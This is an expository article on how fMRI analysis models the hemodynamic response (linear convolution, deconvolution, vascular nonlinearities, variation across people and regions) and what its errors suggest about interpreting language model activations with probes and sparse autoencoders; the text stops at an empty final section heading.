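# Hemodynamic deconvolution in fMRI and what its errors imply for reading language model activations

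## What an fMRI scan measures and what a probe of a language model measures

Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to study the living brain without surgery. Every second or two, a scanner records a signal for each small block of tissue. The signal depends on the oxygen in the blood, and researchers use it to infer the activity of nearby nerve cells. Researchers who study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, make a similar inference. They save the numbers that a network computes while it processes a text, then infer which properties of the text those numbers encode.

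In both fields, researchers use a statistical procedure to draw conclusions from recorded activity. They might conclude that a patch of cortex responds to faces, or that a layer of a network carries information about a noun's grammatical number. Part of such a finding may come from the analysis rather than the activity. Brain imaging researchers have long dealt with this problem because their standard analysis makes an explicit assumption about how blood responds to nerve cell activity, and they have studied what happens when that assumption is wrong.

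Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) compared the two fields in *Probing artificial neural networks*. They pointed out that neuroscientists were training models to read out internal activity more than a decade before machine learning researchers were. They drew lessons about two design choices, the direction in which such a model predicts and how flexible it is. Those lessons don't concern the blood response, so applying what we know about it to language models needs a separate argument.

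### From nerve cells to the BOLD signal

Active nerve cells need energy, and the brain sends extra blood to active areas. Physiologists call this link neurovascular coupling, and Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, stress its spatial precision. The chemistry is still debated, but *Modeling the relationship between neuronal activity and the BOLD signal* describes two likely routes, both starting when nerve cells release the transmitter glutamate at their synapses. In one, the nerve cells themselves release substances that widen nearby small arteries, and in the other, neighboring support cells called astrocytes do so.

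The extra blood brings more oxygen than the tissue uses, so the share of hemoglobin that has given up its oxygen falls. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that blood flow rises by 30 to 50 percent while oxygen consumption rises by only 10 to 15 percent. Deoxygenated hemoglobin distorts the magnetic field around it and makes the scanner's signal decay faster, so the image becomes slightly brighter when there is less of it. This change is the BOLD (blood-oxygenation-level-dependent) signal, an indirect and delayed trace of neural activity. It is typically 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the baseline and peaks four to six seconds after the nerve cells become active. A dip below baseline can follow and last more than 30 seconds, so a burst of activity lasting a fraction of a second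 can affect half a minute of recording.

"Neural activity" can mean synaptic activity or spiking. Koc and colleagues report that the BOLD signal tracks local field potentials, which reflect input and local processing at the synapses, more closely than it tracks spikes, which cells use to send messages over longer distances. In some experiments, the BOLD response did not change when researchers suppressed spiking.

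The BOLD signal can change in the opposite direction to oxygen use. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, had 40 healthy volunteers do mental arithmetic, recall events from their own lives, or rest, and used additional MRI measurements to estimate how much oxygen each voxel (one small block of the image) consumed. Averaged over the regions where arithmetic raised the BOLD signal, blood flow rose 6.5 percent and oxygen use rose 3.1 percent, consistent with the textbook account. Over the regions where the signal fell, neither changed significantly. But in about 40 percent of the individual voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This can happen when flow doesn't outpace oxygen use. On a standard model of the signal, for example, a 23 percent rise in oxygen use with only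 a 5 percent rise in flow lowers the BOLD signal by 1.3 percent. The 40 percent figure doesn't directly measure how often BOLD misrepresents neural activity, because oxygen use is itself a proxy for that activity and Epp and colleagues computed it using a model with its own assumptions. Still, a fall in the BOLD signal is not enough on its own to conclude that the cells were less active.

### The linear convolution model

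Since fMRI offers no direct view of neural activity, an analyst has to reason forward and compare. Henson, Olszowy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Models of the Ageing BOLD Response*, describe the steps: hypothesize some neural activity, compute the signal that it would produce, and check that prediction against the recording. The computation depends on the hemodynamic response function (HRF), the assumed time course of the BOLD signal after one brief burst of neural activity. Write x(t) for the neural activity at time t, and h(s) for the height of the response at a delay s after a burst. The linear convolution model then gives the signal as

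y(t) = Σₛ h(s) x(t − s) + noise.

The fMRI signal at any moment is a weighted sum of past neural activity, where the weight for each past moment depends on how much time has passed since then and how strong the hemodynamic response is after that delay.

The model assumes that the response is linear and time-invariant. Linearity means that doubling the activity doubles the height of the response without changing its shape, and that the responses to two bursts add, even when they overlap. Time-invariance means that a burst produces the same response whenever it occurs. *Linear systems analysis of the fMRI signal* (Boynton, Engel and Heeger, 2012) explains why, under these assumptions, the single curve h is enough to predict the signal for any course of neural activity. A series of brief impulses of different sizes closely approximates any such course. Each impulse produces h, scaled to the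 impulse's size and shifted to its time, and the signal is the sum of these curves.

For example, suppose the response has the values 0, 1, 2, 1 at delays 0 to 3, and two equal events occur at times 0 and 2.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the event at time 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Response to the event at time 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

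The responses to two separate events have merged into one plateau. At time 3, each event contributes half of the recorded value of 2. Recovering this split from the recorded value requires knowing both the response curve and the event times.

Duration and strength are similarly hard to tell apart. Two equal events in direct succession, at times 0 and 1, give the signal 0, 1, 3, 3, 1. A single event 1.5 times as strong gives 0, 1.5, 3, 1.5, which also peaks at 3. Henson and Friston (2006), in *Convolution Models for fMRI*, note that a larger BOLD response in one condition may therefore mean that the cells were more active, or that they were equally active for longer.

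Linearity in this sense concerns only the step from neural activity to the blood response. Boynton and colleagues found that doubling the contrast of a flickering checkerboard less than doubled the BOLD response in visual cortex. They did not count this against the model, because the responses of cells in visual cortex are known to level off in the same way as contrast rises. The defense is reasonable, but it depends heavily on x(t), the neural activity, which experimenters have to assume because they control only the stimulus.

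### Fitting the model to a scan

Most fMRI studies that give people a task put the convolution model to work inside a general linear model, a form of regression. For each type of event the analyst lists the times at which it occurred, convolves that list with an assumed HRF, and so obtains a predicted signal, called a regressor. The regressors stand side by side as the columns of a matrix X, together with columns for disturbances such as head movement. The model for one voxel is then

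y = Xβ + ε,

where y is the recorded time series, ε is the error, and each entry of β is the weight of one regressor. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that leave the smallest squared error, β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Software repeats the fit for every voxel in the brain. A large weight on the "faces" regressor is what researchers have in mind when they report that a voxel responds to faces.

In the example above, suppose the analyst knows when the two events happened but not their strengths, a and b. The predicted signal is 0, a, 2a, a + b, 2b, b, which matches the recorded signal 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 only if a and b both equal 1. Six measurements are more than enough to determine two unknowns, provided the response curve is right.

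According to Ashburner's (2012) history of the widely used analysis software SPM, the software first convolved stimuli with a response function in its 1995 release. The usual response function today is a "canonical" curve, one typical shape used for every person and every brain region. Henson and Friston describe SPM's version as the combination of two bell-like gamma functions, one for a peak with a delay of 6 seconds and one for an undershoot with a delay of 16 seconds, with the peak six times as large as the undershoot. These numbers come from an analysis of a single earlier dataset. Boynton and colleagues recount that another software package, BrainVoyager, took its default parameters from their own early study, which had two subjects, both of them among its authors. They say that many users never change these defaults, and they call this dangerous because the response differs between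 people and between brain areas. They doubt that the parameters still fit even their own brains, now that they are middle-aged.

Pernet (2014), in *Misconceptions in the use of the General Linear Model*, simulated ten events whose true weight was 10 and analyzed them with a response curve that had the right shape but came two seconds too early. The estimated weight fell to 6.96, almost a third too low, because of the timing error alone and not any change in neural activity. A common remedy adds a second regressor, the curve's rate of change, which can absorb small shifts in time. In this simulation it raised the estimate only to between 7.12 and 7.44, depending on how the software handled the overlap between the two regressors. Henson and Friston say the remedy works only for shifts of up to about one second.

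The more thorough alternative assumes no shape at all. The analyst gives each delay after an event its own regressor and lets the data determine the height of the response at that delay. The technical name is a finite impulse response model. Applied to the small example, with both events known to have strength 1, the six recorded values become six equations:

- h(0) = 0
- h(1) = 1
- h(2) + h(0) = 2
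- h(3) + h(1) = 2
- h(2) = 2
- h(3) = 1

They return the curve 0, 1, 2, 1 even though the responses overlap. The method still assumes that responses add and that every event of one type produces the same curve. It also has far more weights to estimate, which makes each estimate noisier. Henson and colleagues used 32 one-second bins in a study of 645 adults aged 18 to 88, and compared the result with models that had fewer parameters. Three free parameters were enough to capture how the response changes with age. In a model of the underlying physiology, most of that change came from blood vessels, in particular from slower blood flow through them, and little came from neural activity. An analyst who used the same fixed curve for every volunteer could easily have mistaken the effects of older blood vessels for reduced neural activity.

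### Why undoing the response is hard

Deconvolution means estimating the underlying activity, or each event's share of it, by undoing the assumed response. Solving for a and b was an easy case, because the event times were known. Often they are not: people lie at rest in the scanner, or watch a film in which nobody can say beforehand which moments matter. The analyst then has to recover the activity at every time point. (Boynton and colleagues also use the word deconvolution for the opposite task, estimating the response curve from known events, and so does part of the literature.)

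Uruñuela, Bolton and colleagues (2023), in *Hemodynamic Deconvolution Demystified*, write the problem as y = Hs + e, where y is the recorded signal, s is the unknown activity at each time point, and e is noise. The columns of H are copies of the response curve, each shifted by one more time step. The equation looks like the general linear model, but it has as many unknowns as measurements, and neighboring columns of H are almost identical because a slow curve shifted by two seconds still mostly overlaps the original. The problem is ill-posed because the response smooths away fast changes in activity, so many different patterns of activity fit the recorded signal about equally well.

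With the toy response, for example, activity that stays at 1 produces a signal that settles at 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 after the first few steps. Activity that alternates between 2 and 0 also produces a signal that settles at 4, because the sum is 2 + 0 + 2 at one step and 0 + 4 + 0 at the next. Away from the edges of the recording, no analysis of the signal alone can distinguish steady activity from this alternation.

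A real hemodynamic response weakens fast changes in neural activity but does not erase them. Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function, and Implications for Granger Causality*, examined simplified versions of three physiological models and found that, for a wide range of plausible parameter values, a stable inverse exists that would recover the activity exactly. The exceptions were parameter values that produce a small initial dip in the response. Deconvolution would therefore often work on a noiseless recording with fine enough sampling, but actual scanners take a sample every second or two and add noise. Boynton and colleagues found that the noise in their recordings was about equally strong at all frequencies, as expected if it enters after the blood response has smoothed the signal. The recording therefore contains rapid noise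 at full strength but only a faint trace of rapid neural activity, and an inverse that amplifies that trace a hundredfold amplifies the noise by the same amount.

Practical methods get out of the difficulty by adding a preference. They choose the activity s that makes

½‖y − Hs‖² + Ω(s)

as small as possible, where the first term measures the misfit to the data and the penalty Ω(s) grows as the activity looks less like what the analyst expects. The choice of penalty decides between candidates that the data leave tied. Faced with steady activity at 1 and flicker between 2 and 0, a penalty on squared size prefers the steady pattern, whose average square is 1 against 2. A penalty on the number of active moments prefers the flicker, which is silent half the time. Uruñuela and colleagues compare two popular methods, one built to find isolated spikes and the other to find blocks of sustained activity.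 They show that the two become equivalent once both use the same penalty. An analysis that returns isolated spikes may thus have found them in the brain, or may have been looking through a method that prefers spikes, and the quality of the fit will not always distinguish the two.

### Activations in a language model

A language model has no blood vessels, and its internal numbers are open to inspection. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lays out, the vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, in most current models only from earlier ones. The second part, a small network known as an MLP, processes each token's vector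 separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that they received. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update for one token is

h′ = h + attention(h, earlier tokens), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Each component of the network adds its output to a running vector for each token without overwriting it, so the vector continues from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens to a shared channel that the components read from and write to. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token.

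The definitions suggest an analogy with a scan, in which token position corresponds to time and a layer corresponds to a brain region. The analogy fails in one important way, because the next layer computes with the saved activation itself, with no slow process like the blood response in between. It still holds for mixing over time, since attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones. An activation at one position can therefore contain contributions from several, like the toy signal at time 3.

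### Which way an analysis predicts

Analyses of brains and of language models differ in what they take as given and what they predict from it.

| Method | Takes as given | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| General linear model in fMRI | Event times and an assumed HRF | The BOLD signal in each voxel |
| Deconvolution | The BOLD signal and an assumed HRF | Neural activity over time |
| Encoding model | Features of the stimulus | A recorded response, in a brain or a network |
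| Probe | Activations | A property of the text |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | The same activation, rebuilt from a few learned directions |

Probes are usually linear. For a yes-or-no property such as "the subject of this sentence is plural", a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it to a probability. Researchers fit the weights on labeled sentences and test them on new ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a boom in such studies between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from individual layers.

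A probe is a decoding model, which predicts a property from activity. An encoding model predicts activity from properties, and the general linear model of fMRI is a simple example. A good score means something different in each case. If a layer has 100 independent, equally variable values per token, and one of them carries grammatical number perfectly, a probe for grammatical number will score 100 percent, but an encoding model that predicts the whole layer from grammatical number will explain 1 percent of its variance. The property is present in the layer but accounts for very little of its activity. Ivanova and colleagues recommend encoding models for deciding which of several sets of features best describes a system, because two sets may be equally easy to decode while one explains far more of the activity.

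In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) applied this to text and speech models. They argue that ordinary probe scores do not show how much different features contribute relative to one another, and that correlations between features can distort the scores. Their "encoding probe" reconstructs activations from features of sound, syntax, vocabulary and speaker identity together. Syntactic and lexical features each contributed something that the other did not. Predicting activations from features does not fully solve the problem of correlated features, though, because a regression can divide credit only among the features it includes. If the researcher leaves a feature out, some of its credit may go to a feature correlated with it.

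A sparse autoencoder (SAE) dispenses with labels. One part of it, the encoder, converts an activation a into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the nonzero entries of z as the weights. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|,

where â is the rebuilt activation and λ sets how strongly the method prefers short lists. Researchers then look at the texts that switch a given direction on and try to put a name to it, such as "legal language" or "French". *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the results as candidate features, which still need a check on their meaning and a causal test. The formula closely resembles the one for deconvolution, with a term for misfit and a penalty that expresses a preference. Uruñuela and colleagues even call their shifted response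 curves the atoms of a dictionary, the same vocabulary that SAE researchers use. In fMRI the analyst fixes the dictionary in advance by assuming an HRF, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary from the activations, under assumptions of its own.

### Decoded, represented, used

Suppose a researcher gives a language model sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", saves the activations at the word "cabinet", and trains a probe to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. The probe is right on 95 percent of new sentences. The researcher might make three different claims based on this result, and each needs different evidence.

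The weakest claim is that the property can be decoded, meaning that some rule leads from the activations to the right answer more often than chance. The probe's score on new sentences establishes this directly, but it may not establish much else. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who inserted a property at random into half of the inputs. Probes could still recover it, so a network may carry information that has no bearing on its task. The claim is even weaker if the probe is flexible enough. Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for the example of a powerful decoder that identifies objects from activity in the retina, the eye's light-sensitive tissue. Such a decoder could work because all visual information passes through the retina, but they don't conclude from this that the retina recognizes objects.

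The model represents the subject's number only if the activation carries that property itself, not just something that accompanied it in the test sentences, and carries it in a form that later layers could use. If most of the plural sentences also contained "many" or "these", the probe may have learned to detect those words. A fair test needs sentences that break this pattern, such as plural sentences without those words. Researchers usually keep probes linear to meet the condition about form, on the view that a later stage could easily compute a weighted sum. Ivanova and colleagues accept linearity as a reasonable stand-in for what later layers could use, but point out that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network easily uses.

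A probe's score cannot settle whether the model uses the property, because that is a question of cause and effect. A researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing the activation at "cabinet" so that the probe's answer switches from plural to singular, and then see whether the model continues with "is" instead of "are". Even a clear result can show that the information matters without showing where the network processes it. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of removing part-of-speech information from an early layer, which will hurt performance even if the network does its part-of-speech processing several layers later.

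All three claims are harder to support with fMRI, because they concern neurons and the analyst has decoded the property from a blood signal. Koc and colleagues note that deeper or faster breathing changes the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens or narrows vessels throughout the brain and can look like a response to a task. If one condition of an experiment makes people hold their breath, a decoder may distinguish the conditions in tissue where the neurons behaved identically. Timing can also cause errors, because part of the signal that follows one event belongs to the event before it. Analysts separate the two by assuming a response curve, and the result is only as good as the match between that curve and the blood vessels' actual response.

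## Whether the fMRI signal follows the linear convolution model

In the mid-1990s, researchers were already analyzing scans as sums of shifted and scaled response curves. In *Linear Systems Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Human V1*, Boynton, Engel and colleagues (1996) ran the first test of whether the BOLD signal behaves that way. They had no direct recordings from their volunteers' nerve cells, so they chose primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive visual input, because animal experiments had already shown how its cells respond to patterns of different contrast.

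### Adding up responses to short stimuli

Two people watched a flickering checkerboard for 3, 6, 12 or 24 seconds, with 24 seconds of plain gray after each presentation. If responses add, the response to 12 seconds of checkerboard should equal the response to 6 seconds plus a copy of it delayed by 6 seconds. The four durations allow six such predictions. Most matched the recordings, but those from the 3-second stimulus were less accurate. Four copies of the response to 3 seconds, each starting 3 seconds after the last, added up to more than the recorded response to 12 seconds.

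In the same recordings, higher contrast enlarged the response without changing its shape, as linear scaling predicts. One curve for each duration, multiplied by one factor for each of three contrasts, accounted for 87 percent of the variance in one person and 99 percent in the other. These percentages are useful mainly for comparing models, because the statistic behind them also rises when the data are noisy. If strong activity had made the blood respond faster, analysts would have needed to know the strength of the activity to choose the curve for measuring it, a circular problem that Boynton and colleagues pointed out in their 2012 review.

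The linear model failed in a further experiment, in which the checkerboard switched on and off in a regular cycle. A 45-second on-off cycle is a sum of sine waves, including one with a 15-second period and a third of the main wave's strength. A linear system responds to each wave separately. A checkerboard with a 15-second cycle produced a clear response even at about a third of full contrast, so the 45-second cycle at full contrast should have produced a visible 15-second ripple, but the researchers found none.

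Dale and Buckner (1997), in *Selective averaging of rapidly presented individual trials using fMRI*, tested the short, separate trials that psychologists often use. They showed a checkerboard for one second, either once or several times in a row, 2 or 5 seconds apart. The responses to successive trials added roughly linearly, with "subtle departures from linearity". They then randomly mixed checkerboards on the left and right of the visual field, as little as 2 seconds apart, and could still map the response to each side. Buckner (1998), in *Event-Related fMRI and the Hemodynamic Response*, cautioned that departures from linearity can be pronounced when events are less than about a second apart.

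These results encouraged psychologists to present brief events in quick succession and rely on additivity to separate the overlapping responses. Boynton and colleagues had not anticipated this use of their work, and additivity had failed for brief events in their own test.

### Why brief events produce more signal than expected

Later experiments found a much larger discrepancy. According to Boynton and colleagues, a 2001 study by Birn and colleagues found that a quarter-second visual stimulus can produce a response three to five times as large as the linear model predicts from responses to longer stimuli.

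The cause could be neural adaptation. Cells in visual cortex fire strongly when a pattern appears and then fire less as it continues, so a short stimulus produces more activity per second than a long one. The blood response could still be linear, and the error would lie in the analyst's assumption that neural activity stays constant throughout the stimulus. Adding adaptation to the 1996 model raised the variance it explained from 77 to 80 percent in one person and from 62 to 70 percent in the other. In 2012, the researchers refitted the data with a separate response strength for each duration. The fitted strength fell steadily from 3 seconds to 24, at about the rate at which cells adapt. The model therefore fails for long stimuli as well as short ones. Short stimuli had probably looked like the exception only because the longer recordings supplied more data points and dominated the original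 fit.

But adaptation cannot be the whole explanation. In a later experiment, Boynton and colleagues changed the contrast gradually to weaken the burst of firing at the start and end of each stimulus. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields from electrical currents in nerve cells, showed that the bursts were weaker, but the BOLD response was still nonlinear.

### Smaller responses to closely spaced events

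The linear model also fails when one event closely follows another, because the second event produces a smaller response than it would alone. Huettel and McCarthy (2000), in *Evidence for a refractory period in the hemodynamic response to visual stimuli*, showed this with half-second checkerboards presented singly or in pairs, and called the effect a refractory period. When the gap is longer than about six seconds, the responses generally add. In a second study, *Regional differences in the refractory period of the hemodynamic response*, ten people saw photographs of faces, either singly or in pairs 1 or 6 seconds apart. The response to the second face, isolated by subtracting the response to a single face from the response to a pair, was reduced by different amounts in different brain regions.

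In *Hemodynamic Nonlinearities Affect BOLD fMRI Response Timing and Amplitude* (2009), de Zwart, van Gelderen and colleagues tried to find out how much of this loss comes from the blood vessels. Interactions between nerve cells in early visual areas last tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whereas blood vessels take seconds to recover. A short gap between stimuli should therefore remove most of the neural interaction and leave the vascular one almost unchanged. The researchers divided each scan into one-second slots and showed either a checkerboard or plain gray in each, in pseudorandom order. Each checkerboard lasted 600 or 800 milliseconds, leaving a gap of 400 or 200 milliseconds before the next slot.

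At these gaps, the response to a checkerboard that followed another was 15 to 20 percent lower than the linear prediction. It also peaked 10 to 12 percent later and lasted 6 to 14 percent longer. MEG recordings with the same stimuli showed no significant interaction between the neural responses. The MEG experiment had only five participants, so it could have missed a small neural effect, but the slower and wider BOLD response also suggests that the nonlinearity comes from the blood vessels.

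Wager, Vazquez and colleagues (2005) measured the effect in longer series of stimuli in *Accounting for nonlinear BOLD effects in fMRI*. Participants pressed buttons each time a quarter-second checkerboard appeared. The checkerboards came one second apart in series of 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 or 11, each followed by 30 seconds of rest. Subtracting the response to five stimuli from the response to six gives the contribution of the sixth, and similar subtractions give those of the second and eleventh. The height and timing of the response to a stimulus depended on its position in the series. Wager and colleagues fitted curves to this dependence and used them to adjust the predicted signal, which improved the model's fit substantially. The nonlinearity was fairly consistent across the visual and motor areas they tested, unlike in the study with faces.

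Estimates of how long the effect lasts differ widely. Wager and colleagues cite a study that found a loss of 17 to 25 percent even at 5 seconds, while de Zwart and colleagues found that a stimulus 3 seconds earlier had a negligible influence. De Zwart and colleagues suggest that earlier estimates vary partly because some include neural effects, such as weaker firing to a repeated picture. An analyst can predict the BOLD signal without knowing where the loss arises, but a researcher who wants to interpret the loss needs to know its source, because only the neural part reflects how the brain processes the two events.

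### Models of the blood vessels

Physiologists have built models that replace the fixed response curve with equations for blood flow, blood volume and oxygen. Novelli and colleagues set out one that the software SPM12 uses by default when it estimates how brain regions influence one another. Neural activity u raises a signal s that widens the vessels, and this signal raises blood flow f:

ds/dt = u − ks − γ(f − 1)

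df/dt = s

Here k and γ set how quickly the signal fades and how strongly increased flow suppresses it. The blood then drains into a vein, which the model treats as a balloon with volume v and deoxygenated hemoglobin content q. All three quantities equal 1 at rest:

τ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

τ dq/dt = f E(f)/E₀ − v^(1/α) q/v

The constant τ is the average time blood takes to pass through the balloon, and α describes the balloon's stiffness. The tissue extracts a fraction E(f) = 1 − (1 − E₀)^(1/f) of the oxygen in the blood, where E₀ is the fraction at rest. Extraction falls as flow rises because the blood spends less time near the tissue.

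The first two equations are linear, so the nonlinearity arises in the vein. When flow settles at a new level f, volume becomes f^α and deoxygenated hemoglobin becomes f^α E(f)/E₀. The standard values E₀ = 0.4 and α = 0.32 give the following results.

| Lasting rise in blood flow | Fall in deoxygenated hemoglobin |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 30% |

Doubling a small rise in blood flow almost doubles its effect on the signal, but doubling a 50 percent rise increases the effect by only two thirds. A second event will therefore add less to the signal than the first if flow is still high. For small changes, the equations of the physiological model reduce to an ordinary convolution, and Novelli and colleagues use this to derive linear response curves whose parameters still have a physical meaning. But flow typically increases by 30 to 50 percent, which is enough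 for the difference between the two models to matter.

A later model by Havlicek and colleagues makes the balloon resist volume changes at first, which agrees better with measurements. It also removes the feedback from blood flow to the signal that widens the vessels, because experiments did not support that feedback. Wager and colleagues describe the slow, elastic behavior of the vessels as the generally accepted main source of vascular nonlinearity. Most psychological studies still use the linear model. More flexible models need many more parameters, and a typical experiment with several conditions may not have enough data to estimate them.

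### Differences between people and brain regions

The model requires the right response curve as well as additivity. Handwerker, Ollinger and D'Esposito (2004) noted in *Variation of BOLD hemodynamic responses across subjects and brain regions* that few studies had examined how differences in the curve between people and regions affect general linear model results.

Within a single region, the response can vary only modestly between healthy adults. Buckner describes a recognition memory experiment with 13 people. In the two regions he examined, one person's response predicted on average 72 percent of the variance in the shape of another's. When he split the participants into groups of six and seven, the two average curves nearly overlapped. But averaging hides individual differences, and the timing of individual responses still ranged over a few seconds.

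Regions within the same brain can differ more. Buckner reports delays on the order of seconds between areas of prefrontal cortex. The later areas might contain different kinds of blood vessels, or their cells might have become active later, and we cannot tell which from the BOLD signal alone. In the 1996 study, the estimated response differed even within one region of one participant, and was faster in the experiment with separate checkerboards than in the one with a regular cycle.

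Disease can change the response more drastically. *Improving the clinical potential of ultra-high field fMRI* (Lima Cardoso, Fischmeister and colleagues, 2016) reviews reports that brain tumors can weaken or delay the response, so that working tissue appears inactive on a scan. Near some tumors, deoxygenated hemoglobin may increase when the tissue becomes active, instead of decreasing as usual. Diseased arteries, caffeine and brain development can also alter the response. The age differences that Henson and colleagues attributed mainly to blood vessels are consistent with these findings.

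Surgeons use fMRI to locate tissue they should avoid cutting, so a missed response can have serious consequences. Lima Cardoso and colleagues tested a method that assumes no response curve. Volunteers repeated the same task many times, and the method selected voxels whose signal followed a similar course on each repetition. In two cases, it identified regions that the standard analysis had missed, where the signal followed the task reliably but changed late or only briefly. The volunteers were all healthy, so the canonical curve can fail to fit some responses even in an ordinary brain.

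### What a falling signal means

Analysts usually take a rise in the signal to mean more neural activity and a fall to mean less. Epp and colleagues cast doubt on this interpretation when they found that BOLD and oxygen use changed in opposite directions in about 40 percent of voxels, but other researchers soon disputed the figure.

Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, reanalyzed the data, which were complete for 38 of the 40 volunteers. When they compared the group averages as Epp and colleagues had, they found opposite signs in about 35 percent of voxels. They objected that an average always has a sign, even when individual measurements vary too much to determine the true direction of change. For example, if oxygen use rose by 1 percent in every voxel and each group average had a standard error of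 4 percentage points, about 40 percent of the averages would be negative by chance. In an earlier simulation with effect sizes from the original study and moderate noise, Huth also found opposite signs in about 40 percent of voxels, although the underlying signals agreed perfectly.

Goltermann and colleagues then classified a voxel only if its average change in oxygen use differed significantly from zero.

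| Voxels with a significant BOLD change | Same direction | Opposite direction | Oxygen change not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,190 | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| BOLD signal rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| BOLD signal fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

A stricter test of whether the two signs agreed consistently from person to person could classify only 75 voxels. It classified 65 of them as agreeing.

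The reanalysis greatly weakens the 40 percent figure, and *eLife*'s editors called its case convincing. But the reanalysis does not show that BOLD and oxygen use agree in the remaining 77 percent. One *eLife* reviewer pointed out that oxygen use in those voxels may not have changed, or may have changed too little to detect. Another asked whether the reanalysis found fewer opposing voxels partly because it selected voxels by a different method.

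The evidence so far supports the usual interpretation of a rising BOLD signal much better than that of a falling one. Where BOLD rose and the direction of the change in oxygen use was clear, oxygen use had almost always risen too. Where BOLD fell, oxygen use had increased in about nine out of ten of the voxels that could be classified. This agrees with earlier studies that combined fMRI with positron emission tomography (PET), which measures metabolism more directly. Some of the disagreement between BOLD and oxygen use could still be measurement error. A reviewer noted that the scanning method may misjudge blood flow and volume in certain voxels, and adding volunteers would reduce random noise but not that kind of error.

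### When the approximation is good enough

The linear model works best for comparing the same region in the same people under two conditions with the same timing, with events several seconds apart or in blocks of equal length. The model may misjudge the size of each response, but it will make a similar error in both conditions. Wager and colleagues warn that this no longer holds if one condition has 20-second blocks and the other 10-second blocks. Saturation then affects the two conditions differently and can create a difference in the BOLD signal without any difference in neural activity.

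Random ordering does not always prevent such errors, because researchers sometimes sort trials by what came before them. Wager and colleagues discuss an experiment on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, with trials 3 seconds apart. The region responded less on trials that followed a type of trial that strongly activates it. The experimenters had predicted this on psychological grounds, but a blood response that had not yet recovered would produce the same pattern.

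Closely spaced trials may also change how conditions compare, even if each condition is equally frequent. In *Nonlinearities in rapid event-related fMRI explained by stimulus scaling*, Heckman, Bouvier and colleagues measured responses to checkerboards of different contrasts in rapid and widely spaced designs. They explained the difference between the designs as stimulus scaling, as if rapid presentation lowered the checkerboards' contrast. This would shrink some responses proportionally more than others. Suppose the response to contrast c is c/(c + 0.5), which levels off as contrast rises. Full contrast then produces twice the response of quarter contrast. If rapid presentation halves the effective contrast, the ratio becomes 2.5. The order of the conditions is unchanged, but an estimate of their relative strength would be wrong.

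Comparisons between regions or between groups of people need more caution, because the response curve may differ. To compare timing, researchers can first measure each region's delay. Buckner reports that Bandettini, O'Craven and Savoy corrected for these delays and could then detect a half-second difference in when neural activity began. Without such a correction, differences between blood vessels can shift the signal by more than half a second.

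## How a wrong response model credits the wrong event

Suppose a volunteer sees a warning cue (event A) and, one time step later, a picture (event B). In one voxel, only the cue causes a signal. The analyst assumes the toy response used earlier, 0, 1, 2, 1. But the blood vessels in this voxel react one step later than the analyst assumes, so the true response is 0, 0, 1, 2, 1. Such a delay is plausible given how much the response varies between regions.

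| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded signal, all of it from A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted signal for A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted signal for B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The prediction for B matches the recording exactly, so least squares gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1. The analyst would conclude that the voxel responds to pictures but not to cues, when the reverse is true. Repeating the same trial would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

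A timing error is easier to notice in an experiment with one type of event because it also makes the fit worse, as the two-second error did in Pernet's simulation. The same happens here if the analyst leaves B out of the model. A gets a weight of 0.67, and 3.3 of the 6 units of squared signal remain unexplained. Adding B removes the poor fit that could have alerted the analyst, and it makes the conclusion worse.

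Loh, Lindquist and Wager (2008), in *Residual Analysis for Detecting Mis-modeling in fMRI*, derived a general formula for such errors. Write X for the analyst's matrix of predicted signals, X + Γ for the correct matrix, and β for the true weights. If the noise is independent from one time point to the next, the estimated weights differ from the true ones on average by

(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀΓβ.

The term Γβ is the part of the true signal that the analyst's model puts in the wrong place. In the example it is 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, which equals the prediction for B minus the prediction for A. The regression can fit this error exactly by subtracting 1 from A's weight and adding 1 to B's. In general, the fit does not reveal a wrong response curve when the error is a linear combination of the regressors.

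### Varying the interval between events

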